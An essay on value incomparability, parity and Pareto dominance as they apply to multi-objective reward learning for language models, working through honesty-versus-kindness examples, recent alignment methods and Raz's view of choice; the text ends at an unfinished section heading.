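# Incommensurable values, parity and Pareto incomparability in reward learning

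## Background: two ways in which options go unranked

Two options are unranked when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a person asks a language model whether their late father's unpublished novel is any good. One reply says, with a little tact, that the prose is competent, the plot sags, and a publisher would probably reject it. Another focuses on the care the father plainly took and leaves out most of the faults. The first reply is more honest and the second is kinder. Someone who thinks it over may firmly deny both that either reply is better and that the two are equally good.

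Philosophers have argued for decades over what it means when someone refuses to rank two options. Engineers face a similar problem when they train language models on several scores at once, such as one for honesty and one for kindness. One reply may score higher on honesty and another on kindness, and the scores alone do not determine which reply is better. The two literatures use some of the same terms for these cases, but it isn't obvious that they are about the same thing.

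### Orders with gaps, and a test for them

An order is complete if, for any two options, one is better than the other or the two are equal. The axiom that an order is complete is called completeness, though philosophers also call it trichotomy for orders of value. People's heights form a complete order. A partial order is also transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z, but it may leave some pairs unranked. For example, "fits inside" is a partial order among boxes, and it leaves a long flat box and a short tall one unranked if neither fits inside the other.

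An unranked pair is easy to mistake for a tie, since in both cases neither option is better. The usual way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test, which starts with two options, A and B, and a slightly better version of A, called A-plus.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. Suppose that A and B are equal. Whatever is better than A is then better than B too, so A-plus is better than B.
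5. That contradicts line 3, so A and B are not equal.

Lines 1 and 5 together leave A and B unranked, so completeness fails. Line 4 depends on a form of transitivity linking "better" and "equal": if x ≻ y and y ∼ z, then x ≻ z.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version, a woman prefers neither $1,000 nor her virtue to the other, and she still has no preference when the offer rises to $1,500. Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to a choice between careers in law and in music, and Ruth Chang later gave the argument its present name.

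The same premises can also be used against transitivity, which Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, complains that almost nobody mentions. Someone who wants to keep completeness can accept lines 1 to 3, infer that A and B are equal, and give up transitivity instead. So a person whose judgments fit the three premises has to drop one of the two axioms, but the test by itself gives no reason to drop completeness rather than transitivity. Judgments of the form "I prefer neither" count against completeness only if there is an independent case for transitivity.

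### How reward learning turns judgments into a score

Reward learning exploits the fact that people can fairly easily say which of two replies is better, even though a formula for a good reply is hard to write. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a loop. People compare pairs of the system's recent outputs. Engineers fit a reward model, typically a neural network that gives each output a number, to those comparisons. They then train the policy, which is the rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, to earn a high reward, and the loop starts again. Here the policy is the language model.

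The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every reply y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

An option has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, so nobody has to supply a score directly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores matter.

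A reward model that gives each reply a single score imposes completeness. Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so the model ranks every pair of replies, whatever the judges thought. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same commitment in the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that one number cannot represent preferences that are incomplete because they involve several scales of value.

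Suppose a pair of options, A and B, passes the small-improvement test, in that judges who must choose split evenly between A and B and between A-plus and B, but prefer A-plus to A three times in four. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three results, because the even splits require A, B and A-plus to have the same score, while the last result requires A-plus to have a higher score than A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives B a score of 0, A-plus about 0.34 and A about −0.34. The fitted model therefore ranks B between A and its improved version, predicting that A-plus beats B 58% of the time and that B beats A 58% of the time, although the judges favoured neither option in either comparison with B. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, when the data do not fit a Bradley-Terry model, training moves towards the one whose predicted preferences are closest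 to the real ones.

When judges split evenly between two replies, half may firmly prefer each one, or all of them may have seen no winner and picked one anyway. The first case need not involve carelessness, since two reasonable annotators may disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. A dataset that records only a preferred and a rejected reply cannot distinguish the two cases. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lets judges declare a tie, which helps with indifference, but it still gives each reply a single score. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers: the first option, the second, indifference, and incomparability. They add that current practice tends to discard samples on which a judge will not choose, as if the judge had made an error.

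*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes from the use of forced choices that the present alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". The form of the data alone doesn't seem to me enough to support that conclusion. A forced choice destroys information only when the judge has a gap in their ranking to report, and people dispute how often that happens and what the gap amounts to.

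### One head per principle

A reward model usually has a single output, called a reward head, but engineers can also give each principle its own head. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, compares a single-head reward model with one whose parallel heads separately score principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The parallel version predicted preferences more accurately on the validation data. It also produces a weighted total, which is used to train the policy.

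If the scores aren't added into a total, each reply has a list of scores. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) sets up training this way, with one component of the reward for each objective. Each score alone still ranks every pair of replies. Pairs go unranked only when someone considers the scores together and declines to trade one against another.

One option Pareto-dominates another, and so ranks above it, if it scores at least as well on every head and better on at least one. Two options are Pareto-incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some head. An option is undominated if no available option dominates it. The same definitions apply to whole policies, using average scores instead of the scores of single replies. A policy is Pareto-optimal, in the sense of *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), if no other policy dominates it.

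Suppose an honesty head and a kindness head both score six possible replies about the novel from 0 to 10. A is the fair verdict and B is the gentler reply.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Dominates | Pareto-incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | D | B, C |
| A-plus | 8.2 | 5.1 | A, D | B, C |
| A-large | 9.5 | 6 | A, A-plus, C, D | B |
| B | 5 | 8 | none | A, A-plus, A-large, C, D |
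| C | 6 | 6 | D | A, A-plus, B |
| D | 5.2 | 1 | none | B |

B is Pareto-incomparable with all five other replies. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so B does not dominate D even though D is only 0.2 ahead on honesty and 7 behind on kindness. With all six replies available, only A-large and B are undominated. Without A-large, the undominated replies are A-plus, B and C.

A, B and A-plus pass the small-improvement test. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A-plus dominates A, by 0.2 on honesty and 0.1 on kindness, but it does not dominate B, which is still 2.9 ahead on kindness. Raleigh's reversal does not apply here. Two replies are equal in the Pareto order only if their scores are identical, and whatever dominates one must then dominate the other, so transitivity holds and completeness fails. The reversal remains available when the premises come from a person's judgment of which reply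 is better.

### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six ideas that philosophers have called incommensurability, including that two values cannot both be fully realised, that they do not reduce to a single value, and that any amount of one outranks any amount of the other. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "incommensurable" to any two things when neither is better and they are not equally good.

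Chang's recommended definitions are the most useful here. Values are incommensurable when they share no unit in which amounts of one can be exchanged for amounts of the other. Options are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them. A positive comparison describes how two things relate, not merely how they fail to. Every comparison needs a covering value, the respect in which someone compares the options. For example, a stick can be longer than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. For the replies about the novel, a covering value might be how good each reply is as an answer to a grieving son or daughter.

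Incomparable options cannot share a unit of value, because such a unit would let us compare them. But options that share no unit can still be comparable. Chang shows this with justice and mercy in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Even if no unit measures both values, a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. In the example of the novel, honesty and kindness may have no rate of exchange, but we can still rank reply A above reply D because A scores higher on both.

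Scoring honesty and kindness on matching scales does not supply a covering value either, because nothing in the scoring makes a point of honesty worth the same as a point of kindness. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, raises this objection to separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness, and proposes asking judges which response is better with respect to benefiting humanity. That would give the comparison a covering value. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the answers would again place every reply on a single scale. The proposal therefore avoids an arbitrary exchange rate but brings back completeness.

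Calling two options "unranked" does not imply that they are incomparable. Chang thinks that some unranked options are comparable by a fourth relation, parity, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. "Pareto-incomparable" is a narrower term and, despite its name, means only that each option is better than the other on at least one criterion.

It is therefore an open question whether Pareto incomparability is the same as the incomparability philosophers debate. Drago and colleagues treat the two as closely linked, interpreting a judge's refusal to choose as a sign that objectives conflict and neither option dominates. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, by contrast, Wang (2025) distinguishes having several objectives from having incommensurable options (in the encyclopedia's sense), because the latter depends on what the agent does and does not prefer.

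The person who asked about the novel will still receive a reply, but if A and B are the only candidates, the Pareto comparison rules out neither. Chang reports that many philosophers believe a choice between two options is justified only if the chosen one is better than the other or as good. If they are right and the two replies really are incomparable, neither choice would be justified.

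## The engineers' position: Pareto dominance postpones the trade-off

Engineers can answer that nobody has to choose between A and B during development. On this view, they should keep the honesty and kindness scores separate, discard every option that another dominates, and leave the choice among the rest to someone with the standing to make it, perhaps the user, the company deploying the model or a regulator.

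### Why keep the scores apart

Adding the scores loses information that someone may need later. A and B both total 13, so an engineer who keeps only the totals can't tell them apart. Suppose a publisher wants blunt readers' reports, while a bereavement charity wants gentle ones. If the engineer keeps both scores, the publisher can double the weight on honesty, which puts A ahead by 21 to 18, and the charity can double the weight on kindness, which puts B ahead by the same margin. A total also misrepresents anyone who declines to rank A and B, because it treats the two replies as equal.

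The argument comes from research on reinforcement learning with several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2013) pointed out that little of the existing work explained why anyone needed special methods for several objectives, or which problems people could not simply reduce to a single objective. It describes three situations that call for a separate score for each objective. In the first, nobody knows the weights while the system is learning, but someone will supply them before it acts. In the second, people cannot state their weights but can choose once they see the alternatives. In the third, people know exactly how to combine the scores, but the formula is not a weighted sum, which makes the combined problem hard for standard algorithms.

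Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treated multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. One reward can represent a weighted combination once someone has fixed the weights, but that doesn't help a designer who has to build the system before the weights are known.

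*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies a modified version of the argument to language models, recommending rewards with several components partly because they make hard choices visible. Its example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The paper models such decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options under separate concepts, commensurate the results as far as they can, and then decide. Multi-objective learning can implement this scheme with one reward component for each evaluation. The commensurating stage might put honesty strictly first, or require a minimum of honesty and then maximise kindness. It may also leave some pairs of options permanently unranked.

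The engineering view does not depend on that last possibility. In the situations Roijers and colleagues describe, A and B are unranked in the Pareto order because nobody has settled how much weight honesty carries. If it carries more than half the weight, A comes first, and if it carries less than half, B does. There may be a correct weight that nobody has found, as defenders of a single scale would expect, or there may be no correct weight at all. The main attraction of the view is that an engineer can build the system without taking a side in this dispute among philosophers, though Wang argues that the view also leaves Pareto methods unable to recognise a hard choice.

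### What the order ranks

The options so far have been single replies, but training adjusts a whole policy. Engineers therefore compare policies by their vectors of expected scores:

$$J(\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}[r_1(x,y)],\ \ldots,\ \mathbb{E}[r_K(x,y)]\big)$$

Here x is a prompt drawn from the training mix, y is a reply the policy π produces for it, and r₁ to r_K are the reward heads. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) defines the reward for each objective this way, averaging over replies and then over prompts. A policy can dominate another on these averages without dominating it on every reply.

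A policy that answers the question about the novel with A half the time and B half the time averages 6.5 on both honesty and kindness. It dominates a policy that always sends C, which averages 6 on both. But the person who asked will receive either A or B, and neither reply dominates C.

The table below shows further effects of averaging over prompts. Policies P and Q answer two equally common prompts, and each pair of numbers gives P's lead over Q on honesty, then kindness.

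| Lead of P over Q | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked on each prompt, unranked on average | (+1, +5) | (−5, −1) | (−2, +2) |
| Unranked on each prompt, ranked on average | (+3, −1) | (−1, +3) | (+1, +1) |

In the upper row, P is better on both heads for prompt 1 and Q is better on both for prompt 2, so honesty and kindness do not conflict on either prompt. Yet neither policy is better on both averages. A model that answered prompt 1 as P does and prompt 2 as Q does would dominate both, with an average lead of (+0.5, +2.5) over Q and (+2.5, +0.5) over P. The gap in the ranking of P and Q therefore reflects which policies the engineer happened to train. It may persist if one network cannot learn to combine the two behaviours, but the cause would then be the network's limits rather than a conflict between the values.

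In the lower row, each prompt presents a real conflict between honesty and kindness, but the averages hide it. P is less kind than Q to the person who sent prompt 1, and its greater kindness to the person who sent prompt 2 makes up for this in the average. Ranking policies by Pareto dominance on averages therefore avoids trading honesty against kindness, but still trades kindness to one person against kindness to another. The rate of that trade depends on the mix of prompts. P dominates Q as long as prompt 1 makes up between 25% and 75% of the traffic. At 80%, P's average lead over Q becomes (+2.2, −0.2), and the two policies are unranked again.

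The trade between prompts also assumes that a one-point difference on a head means the same thing for every prompt. If the heads are Bradley-Terry models, that difference measures how reliably judges prefer one reply to another, not how much the difference between the replies matters. Judges may agree as reliably about the kinder way to recommend a font as about the kinder way to discuss a dead parent's book, though kindness matters more in the second case.

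### Weighting the average, or averaging the weighted score

Suppose that someone with the standing to choose finally supplies a rule f that turns honesty and kindness into one number. An engineer can apply the rule to the policy's average scores, or apply it to each reply and then average the results:

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{r})\big]$$

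Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the quantity on the left the scalarised expected return and the one on the right the expected scalarised return. They are equal if f is a weighted sum, but with other rules they can differ enough to reverse a ranking.

One possible rule is that a reply is only as good as its lower score. Applying this rule to each policy's average scores gives 6.5 for the half-and-half policy and 6 for the policy that always sends C. Applying it to each reply before averaging gives A and B 5 each, so the half-and-half policy averages 5 and the policy that always sends C does better, with 6.

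*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports Roijers and colleagues' advice to combine the averages when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". A daily commute might fit, since a traveller can accept a slow morning in exchange for cheaper travel over the month. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives a contrasting example, a treatment that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average patient's.

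A language model meets half of the condition in that advice, because its policy runs millions of times but the returns go to different people. The person who asked about the novel gets nothing from a kinder reply to someone else. That seems to favour applying the rule to each reply. Hayes and colleagues note that many learning algorithms cannot do this when the rule isn't a weighted sum. Those algorithms compute the value of a step as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and a non-linear rule cannot be split up that way. This is less of an obstacle for single replies, since a complete reply can be treated as one action, as Lu and Jiang do when they compute its combined score before averaging.

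The choice also affects how much of the decision Pareto dominance postpones. Discarding dominated policies is safe if the eventual rule is a weighted sum, or if it applies to averages and never penalises a higher score. It is not safe if some other rule applies to each reply, because the half-and-half policy dominates C on average scores but loses to it under a per-reply rule that someone might sensibly adopt. An engineer who discards C has therefore made part of the decision that the method was meant to leave to others.

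### Where current methods settle it

A deployed model has to produce an answer, so any method must introduce a weight, a threshold or a default at some point. The methods from 2025 and 2026 do this at quite different stages.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires weights before training starts but needs no reward model. The method takes a separate set of comparisons for each principle and computes a loss from each set. The loss is a number that falls as the policy favours the replies that judges preferred more strongly. At each training step, the method then does four things.

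1. It computes the gradient of each loss, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and averages the gradients using the user's weights.
2. It looks for a correction that would most help whichever principle stands to gain least from that average.
3. It caps each principle's share of the correction at that principle's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a correction that gave the second principle a share of 0.6 would have that share cut to 0.2.
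4. It adds the correction to the average and updates the model.

Earlier methods of this family searched for updates that harm no principle and did not use weights. Such a search stops at a point where no small change improves everything. There are many such points, and Chen and colleagues observe that the search may stop at an arbitrary one. Without weights, the starting point and the path of training therefore settle the trade-off. Chen and colleagues prove that, with weights and the cap, training approaches a point where the weighted total of the losses also stops improving.

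They tested the method on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the principles. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. When the weights were unequal, two rival methods generally improved the favoured principle at the expense of the other, while the new method improved both. Across five settings of the weights, it also achieved the best combinations of quality and brevity on both models they trained. This is good evidence for the engineers' position because it suggests that some apparent trade-offs come from poor optimisation, and nobody needs weights to prefer a model that is better on both principles.

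A second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, supports a narrower conclusion. A language model acting as judge chose the new method's replies in 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and in 47% to 71% when the weights were equal. But the judge was instructed to put harmlessness first, so the results only show how the method performs under that priority. A judge with a different priority might have chosen differently.

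*Beyond Compromise* also takes weights at the start, but its method sometimes overrides them. For each token, or piece of a word, that the model writes, the method estimates an advantage for every principle, meaning how much better or worse than expected the token is on that principle. If a token is bad for principle k while the weighted advantage of the other principles, S, is positive, the method multiplies the penalty from k by

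$$m_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S/\tau}}$$

where τ is a setting called the temperature. The weights enter when the method computes S and again when it adds up the advantages. The idea is that a temporary loss on one principle may lead to a policy that is better on all of them.

Suppose a token gains 0.1 on honesty and loses 0.2 on kindness, with equal weights. The plain weighted sum is −0.05, so training would discourage the token. At a temperature of 0.05, the method cuts the kindness penalty to about 24%, which raises the sum to +0.026, so training encourages the token instead. The paper proves that this reduction fades as training converges, under assumptions about how noisy the estimates are, but acknowledges that it might last longer in practice.

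With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method scored 5.71 and 9.28 out of 10 from a judge model. A rival based on harmless updates scored lower on both, at 5.18 and 8.87. A model trained on only one of the principles scored 5.79 and 8.47, higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, so the Pareto order does not rank it against the new method. The paper ranks the new method first by averaging the two scores, which again weights them equally.

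The temperature may matter as much as the weights. In one test, a temperature of 0.01 produced scores of 0.97 for humour and 1.71 for helpfulness, while 0.05 produced 1.69 and 0.83. The totals are almost the same, at 2.68 and 2.52, but the first model is much more helpful and the second much funnier. Some of the difference may be noise between training runs, but an engineer who tunes the temperature for the best total could unintentionally choose between humour and helpfulness.

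Stating a weight does not guarantee a matching result even when a method obeys it. Lu and Jiang prove that, for a small training step of size η, the expected score on objective m changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

where s is the combined score. An objective improves if the replies with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. Apply this to the policy that sends A and B equally often, with a weight w on honesty. The covariance is 2.25(2w − 1) for honesty and exactly the opposite for kindness. At w = 0.51, then, honesty rises and kindness falls, and further training pushes the policy towards always sending A unless something holds it back, such as a penalty for departing from the original model. A weight of 0.51 expresses near-indifference between the principles, but it can produce a model that consistently sacrifices one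 of them.

Lu and Jiang found a similar pattern when they trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine existing ways of combining the scores. On one small model, eight of the nine sacrificed accuracy to improve concision and clarity, and the ninth failed to learn. On a slightly larger and newer model, only the plain weighted sum sacrificed accuracy in this way. Their own method raises an objective's weight whenever that objective's covariance with the training signal falls below a floor. On the first model, it ended with 43.5% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for fixed weights. The trade-off between objectives therefore depends partly on the floor, although the initial weights appeared to set it.

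Some people may find a minimum easier to state than a weight. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one primary objective and keeps the others above adjustable thresholds, so choosing the primary objective and the thresholds determines the trade-off. Suppose only A, B and C are available, honesty is primary, and kindness must reach 5.5. If every reply has to meet the threshold, the answer is C. If only the average has to meet it, sending A five times in six and B once does better, averaging 7.5 on honesty and 5.5 on kindness, but five people in six receive a reply below the minimum.

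The decision can also wait until the model is in use. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give one language model several output layers called action heads, which are parts of the policy, not reward heads. Each head trains on comparisons for a single objective and turns the model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. When the model writes, it adds up these scores using weights that the user can change without retraining. The weights are equal by default, as they were during training.

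Shen and colleagues tested the heads on comparisons where the helpfulness and honesty judgments disagreed. The results show that separate heads help, but only up to a point.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5800 | 0.3042 |
| One head trained on the pooled comparisons | 0.3397 | 0.0734 |
| Weighted objectives fixed during training | 0.6125 | 0.3386 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.6201 | 0.3503 |
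| Honesty head | 0.6047 | 0.3602 |
| Equal mixture of heads | 0.6123 | 0.3527 |

Pooling contradictory judgments made the model far worse on both objectives than before training. Every version with separate heads dominates both the untrained and the pooled model, so following the engineers' advice to keep the scores apart improves both objectives here without anyone choosing a trade-off. But the helpfulness head, the honesty head and their mixture are Pareto-incomparable with one another, and the equal weights used to select the mixture are only a default. The model with fixed weights is also Pareto-incomparable with the mixture, but only because it leads by 0.0002 in helpfulness, which could easily be noise. With a slightly different result, the mixture would have dominated it.

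The method that postpones the choice longest comes from Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. They produce a small portfolio of policies and let a user or developer select one. For any set of weights w that add up to 1, they define the value of a policy as its weighted expected score, minus a penalty f for departing from a reference model:

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] - f(\pi)$$

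For every such w, the portfolio must contain at least one policy whose value is close to the best achievable. The algorithm starts with a grid of possible weights and trains a policy for one of them. For each remaining point, it checks whether an existing policy is good enough and trains a new one only if it cannot show this. It can often show this with little computation, because the best value midway between two sets of weights is never more than the average of the best values at those two. Finally, it removes redundant policies.

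On a task with four reward dimensions, the grid held 14,911 sets of weights. The algorithm trained 11 or 12 policies and kept 5. In the worst case over the weights tested, its portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable value than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, although those required training fewer policies. Equal weights do not always produce behaviour midway between two principles, so someone who adopts them as a neutral compromise may get the answer that one principle alone would give. This happened on another task, where the weights were applied while the model wrote its reply and not during training. Asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model gave almost the same reply with equal weights on two principles as with all the weight on one of them. The new algorithm chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced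 a noticeably different reply.

The portfolio guarantee covers only weighted sums. For any weights on honesty and kindness, either A or B scores at least 6.5 and C scores 6, so a portfolio can satisfy the guarantee without including a policy like C. The method still suits people who cannot state their weights but can compare finished alternatives. Kim and colleagues suggest showing them score profiles and sample replies, since even a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may dislike the policy that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. Someone who studies the samples may find a favourite, but may also find two policies that they can't rank, even when one improves slightly. The method offers no further help in that case, because it relies on their judgment to supply the missing weight.

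## Raz: no comparison holds, and the will chooses

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz thought that sometimes neither of two options is better and the two are not equal. People may then fail to rank them, however carefully they study them, and there is no missing weight to find. Someone who chooses one of them has not discovered that it is better. Raz set out this view in chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and later based an account of human action on it.

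### What Raz means by "incommensurable"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not of equal value. The definition mentions only three relations, so on its own it means only that the options are unranked. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, attributes a stronger view to Raz, on which the three relations definitely do not hold and no other comparison holds either. That makes the options incomparable, whereas Chang thinks some of them are on a par. "Definitely" excludes cases in which language is too vague to settle whether either option is better, which Raz recognises but treats as a separate phenomenon.

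Raz uses the small-improvement test to identify incommensurable options. Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, illustrates it with a buyer who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda, and still can't when the Honda is a few dollars cheaper. Raz regards passing the test as sufficient for incommensurability but not necessary, so two options that fail it may still be incommensurable.

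He also insists that being incommensurable is different from being roughly equal. "Roughly equal" can mean that two options differ only slightly in value, or that the choice between them matters little. Some incommensurable options may be like that, such as two desserts. But careers in law and music can be incommensurable even though the choice will shape decades of someone's life, and a person who says that neither is better doesn't mean that they are close in value. A reward model with a single score cannot represent this difference. If judges split evenly between two replies, the fitted scores will be close, just as they would if the replies differed only by a comma.

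### Why a friend does not name a price

Raz also argues from what it takes to have a friend at all. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, introduces this argument with an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. "Money" here stands for the ordinary goods it buys, such as a car or a cruise, but not for something like a life-saving operation. Raz's own example is an offer of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Chang reconstructs the argument as follows.

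1. Most people would refuse the offer, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept.
2. These responses are part of friendship. Social conventions establish what a friendship is, and someone who lacks the responses has a different kind of relationship.
3. The refusal expresses respect for the friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship compares with money.
4. That belief cannot be that friendship is worse than money or equal to it, because neither belief would explain the respect. It cannot be that friendship is better, because people would then be willing to buy friends, and they are not.
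5. The belief must therefore be that friendship and money are incomparable, and anyone who is a friend must hold it.

Raz limits this thesis, called constitutive incommensurability, to direct exchanges. Many people move away from a friend for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant at the thought. The job competes with friendship as one part of a life among others, whereas taking money not to see a friend treats the friend as something for sale. Similarly, people who would refuse any sum to let someone die may still think that a government should limit what it spends on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine.

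Raz writes that people who care more about money than friends are "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong", but that they are incapable of having friends. He does not claim that anyone who takes the billionaire's money has failed to grasp what friendship is worth. Friendship and money are therefore incomparable for those who take part in friendship and may be comparable for those who don't, and there is no neutral standpoint from which either group is right.

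Raz himself suggests a reply to the fourth step, that a more detailed ranking could explain the same behaviour. If people cared most about not exchanging friendship for money directly, then about having friends, and then about having money, they would refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, while still thinking friendship better than money. Raz accepts that such a ranking fits people's choices but denies that it captures how they value friendship. If friendship were better, he argues, those who give it up for money would be acting against reason, and most people don't think they are. Chang replies that whether friendship is better depends on what else is in a person's life. Someone with the necessities but no close relationships should choose friends over luxuries, while someone who already has many close relationships might reasonably choose the luxuries.

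She also doubts that people are unwilling to buy friends. They may be unable to, because friendship needs a shared history, which can't be bought. If God offered a lonely yacht owner a past and future with a friend in exchange for the yacht, the owner would and should accept.

A more basic problem with the fifth step is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is just as incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a higher regard for friendship. When people praise a pianist's performance as "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than others, which is a comparison. Chang adds that a person who had never thought about whether friendship and money are comparable would not lose her friends by deciding, after some philosophical reflection, that friendship is worth more than a dollar. She might lose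 them if she were willing to sell a friend for a dollar.

These objections seem to defeat the claim that friends must hold a belief about incomparability, but they don't refute the first two steps. Friendship may well require people to refuse certain exchanges without requiring any theory of how values compare. Chang's complaint that Raz makes incomparability relative to social conventions is less damaging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if choosing money over companionship isn't against reason, then there is no general way to resolve a conflict between the two, which is already a basic kind of incommensurability.

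### Reasons make options eligible, and the will takes one

If reasons often fail to single out one option, they cannot fully explain people's actions. Raz therefore contrasts two conceptions of agency. On the rationalist conception, a person normally does what she believes the strongest reasons support. On the classical conception, which he defends, she normally chooses among several options she considers rationally eligible. An option is eligible if no available option is better, so that choosing it would not go against reason. Elson imagines five takeaway restaurants in Reading that are better than all the others in town but unranked against one another. A diner can rule out the others by reason, but she then chooses one of the five by will, without any further reason.

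Ties pose little threat to the rationalist conception. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of beans still does what the strongest reasons support, even though they support taking any of the other cans equally. If options are incomparable, however, none is at least as good as all the others. Raz needs such cases to be common, since rare ones would be mere anomalies. As Elson reconstructs his argument, only people's desires could plausibly settle so many comparisons, and Raz denies that desires provide reasons, so reasons usually leave several incomparable options. Elson rejects this conclusion because he thinks it is often merely vague which option is better.

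The premise about desires affects the engineers' plan to let users supply the weights. On Raz's view, a user who sets the weight on honesty to 0.7 has chosen among eligible policies. She has not discovered that honesty matters more than kindness, and her wanting honesty does not make it matter more. Giving her that choice may still be worthwhile, but a developer who later treated 0.7 as evidence of how much honesty is worth would be misreading it.

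If the reasons have run out, why do people continue to agonise over two houses after deciding that neither is better? Elson gives an explanation that Raz could accept, although Elson directs it at an argument of Chang's. Elson once kept researching travel insurance after finding what looked like the best policy, because more checking made a costly mistake less likely and he valued the reassurance. Likewise, a house hunter may keep deliberating because they suspect that the two houses are incomparable but aren't sure.

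Donald Regan finds choices of the kind Raz describes unintelligible. Someone who chooses to become a clarinettist rather than a lawyer can explain what is good about music. But she knows that law is good too, so her explanation does not tell us why she chose music over law. If nothing does, it looks as if the decision simply happened to her. Regan avoids the problem by denying that any options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his claim that of any two items, specified well enough, either one has more intrinsic value or they are "precisely equal in value".

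Raz accepts the gap in the explanation but denies that it is a defect. *Beyond Rationalism* describes him as conceding that a person's view of her reasons normally isn't enough to explain her actions. Raz (1999) concludes in *Incommensurability and agency* that reasons alone cannot explain what people want. The clarinettist acted for a reason, what is good about music, and had no better option. This makes her choice intelligible, though choosing law would have been intelligible too.

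Regan's demand seems too strong, because equal options also fail to meet it. The shopper has no reason to take one can rather than the next, yet nobody finds the purchase mysterious. Regan could answer that the chosen can matches everything the shopper gives up, whereas the clarinettist gives up a good that music doesn't replace. He and Raz would then disagree about whether a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative or only no worse than any. Raz needs only the second, weaker condition. His account predicts that some choices will lack a full explanation, so pointing this out does not refute him.

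### Would reward heads represent Raz's friend?

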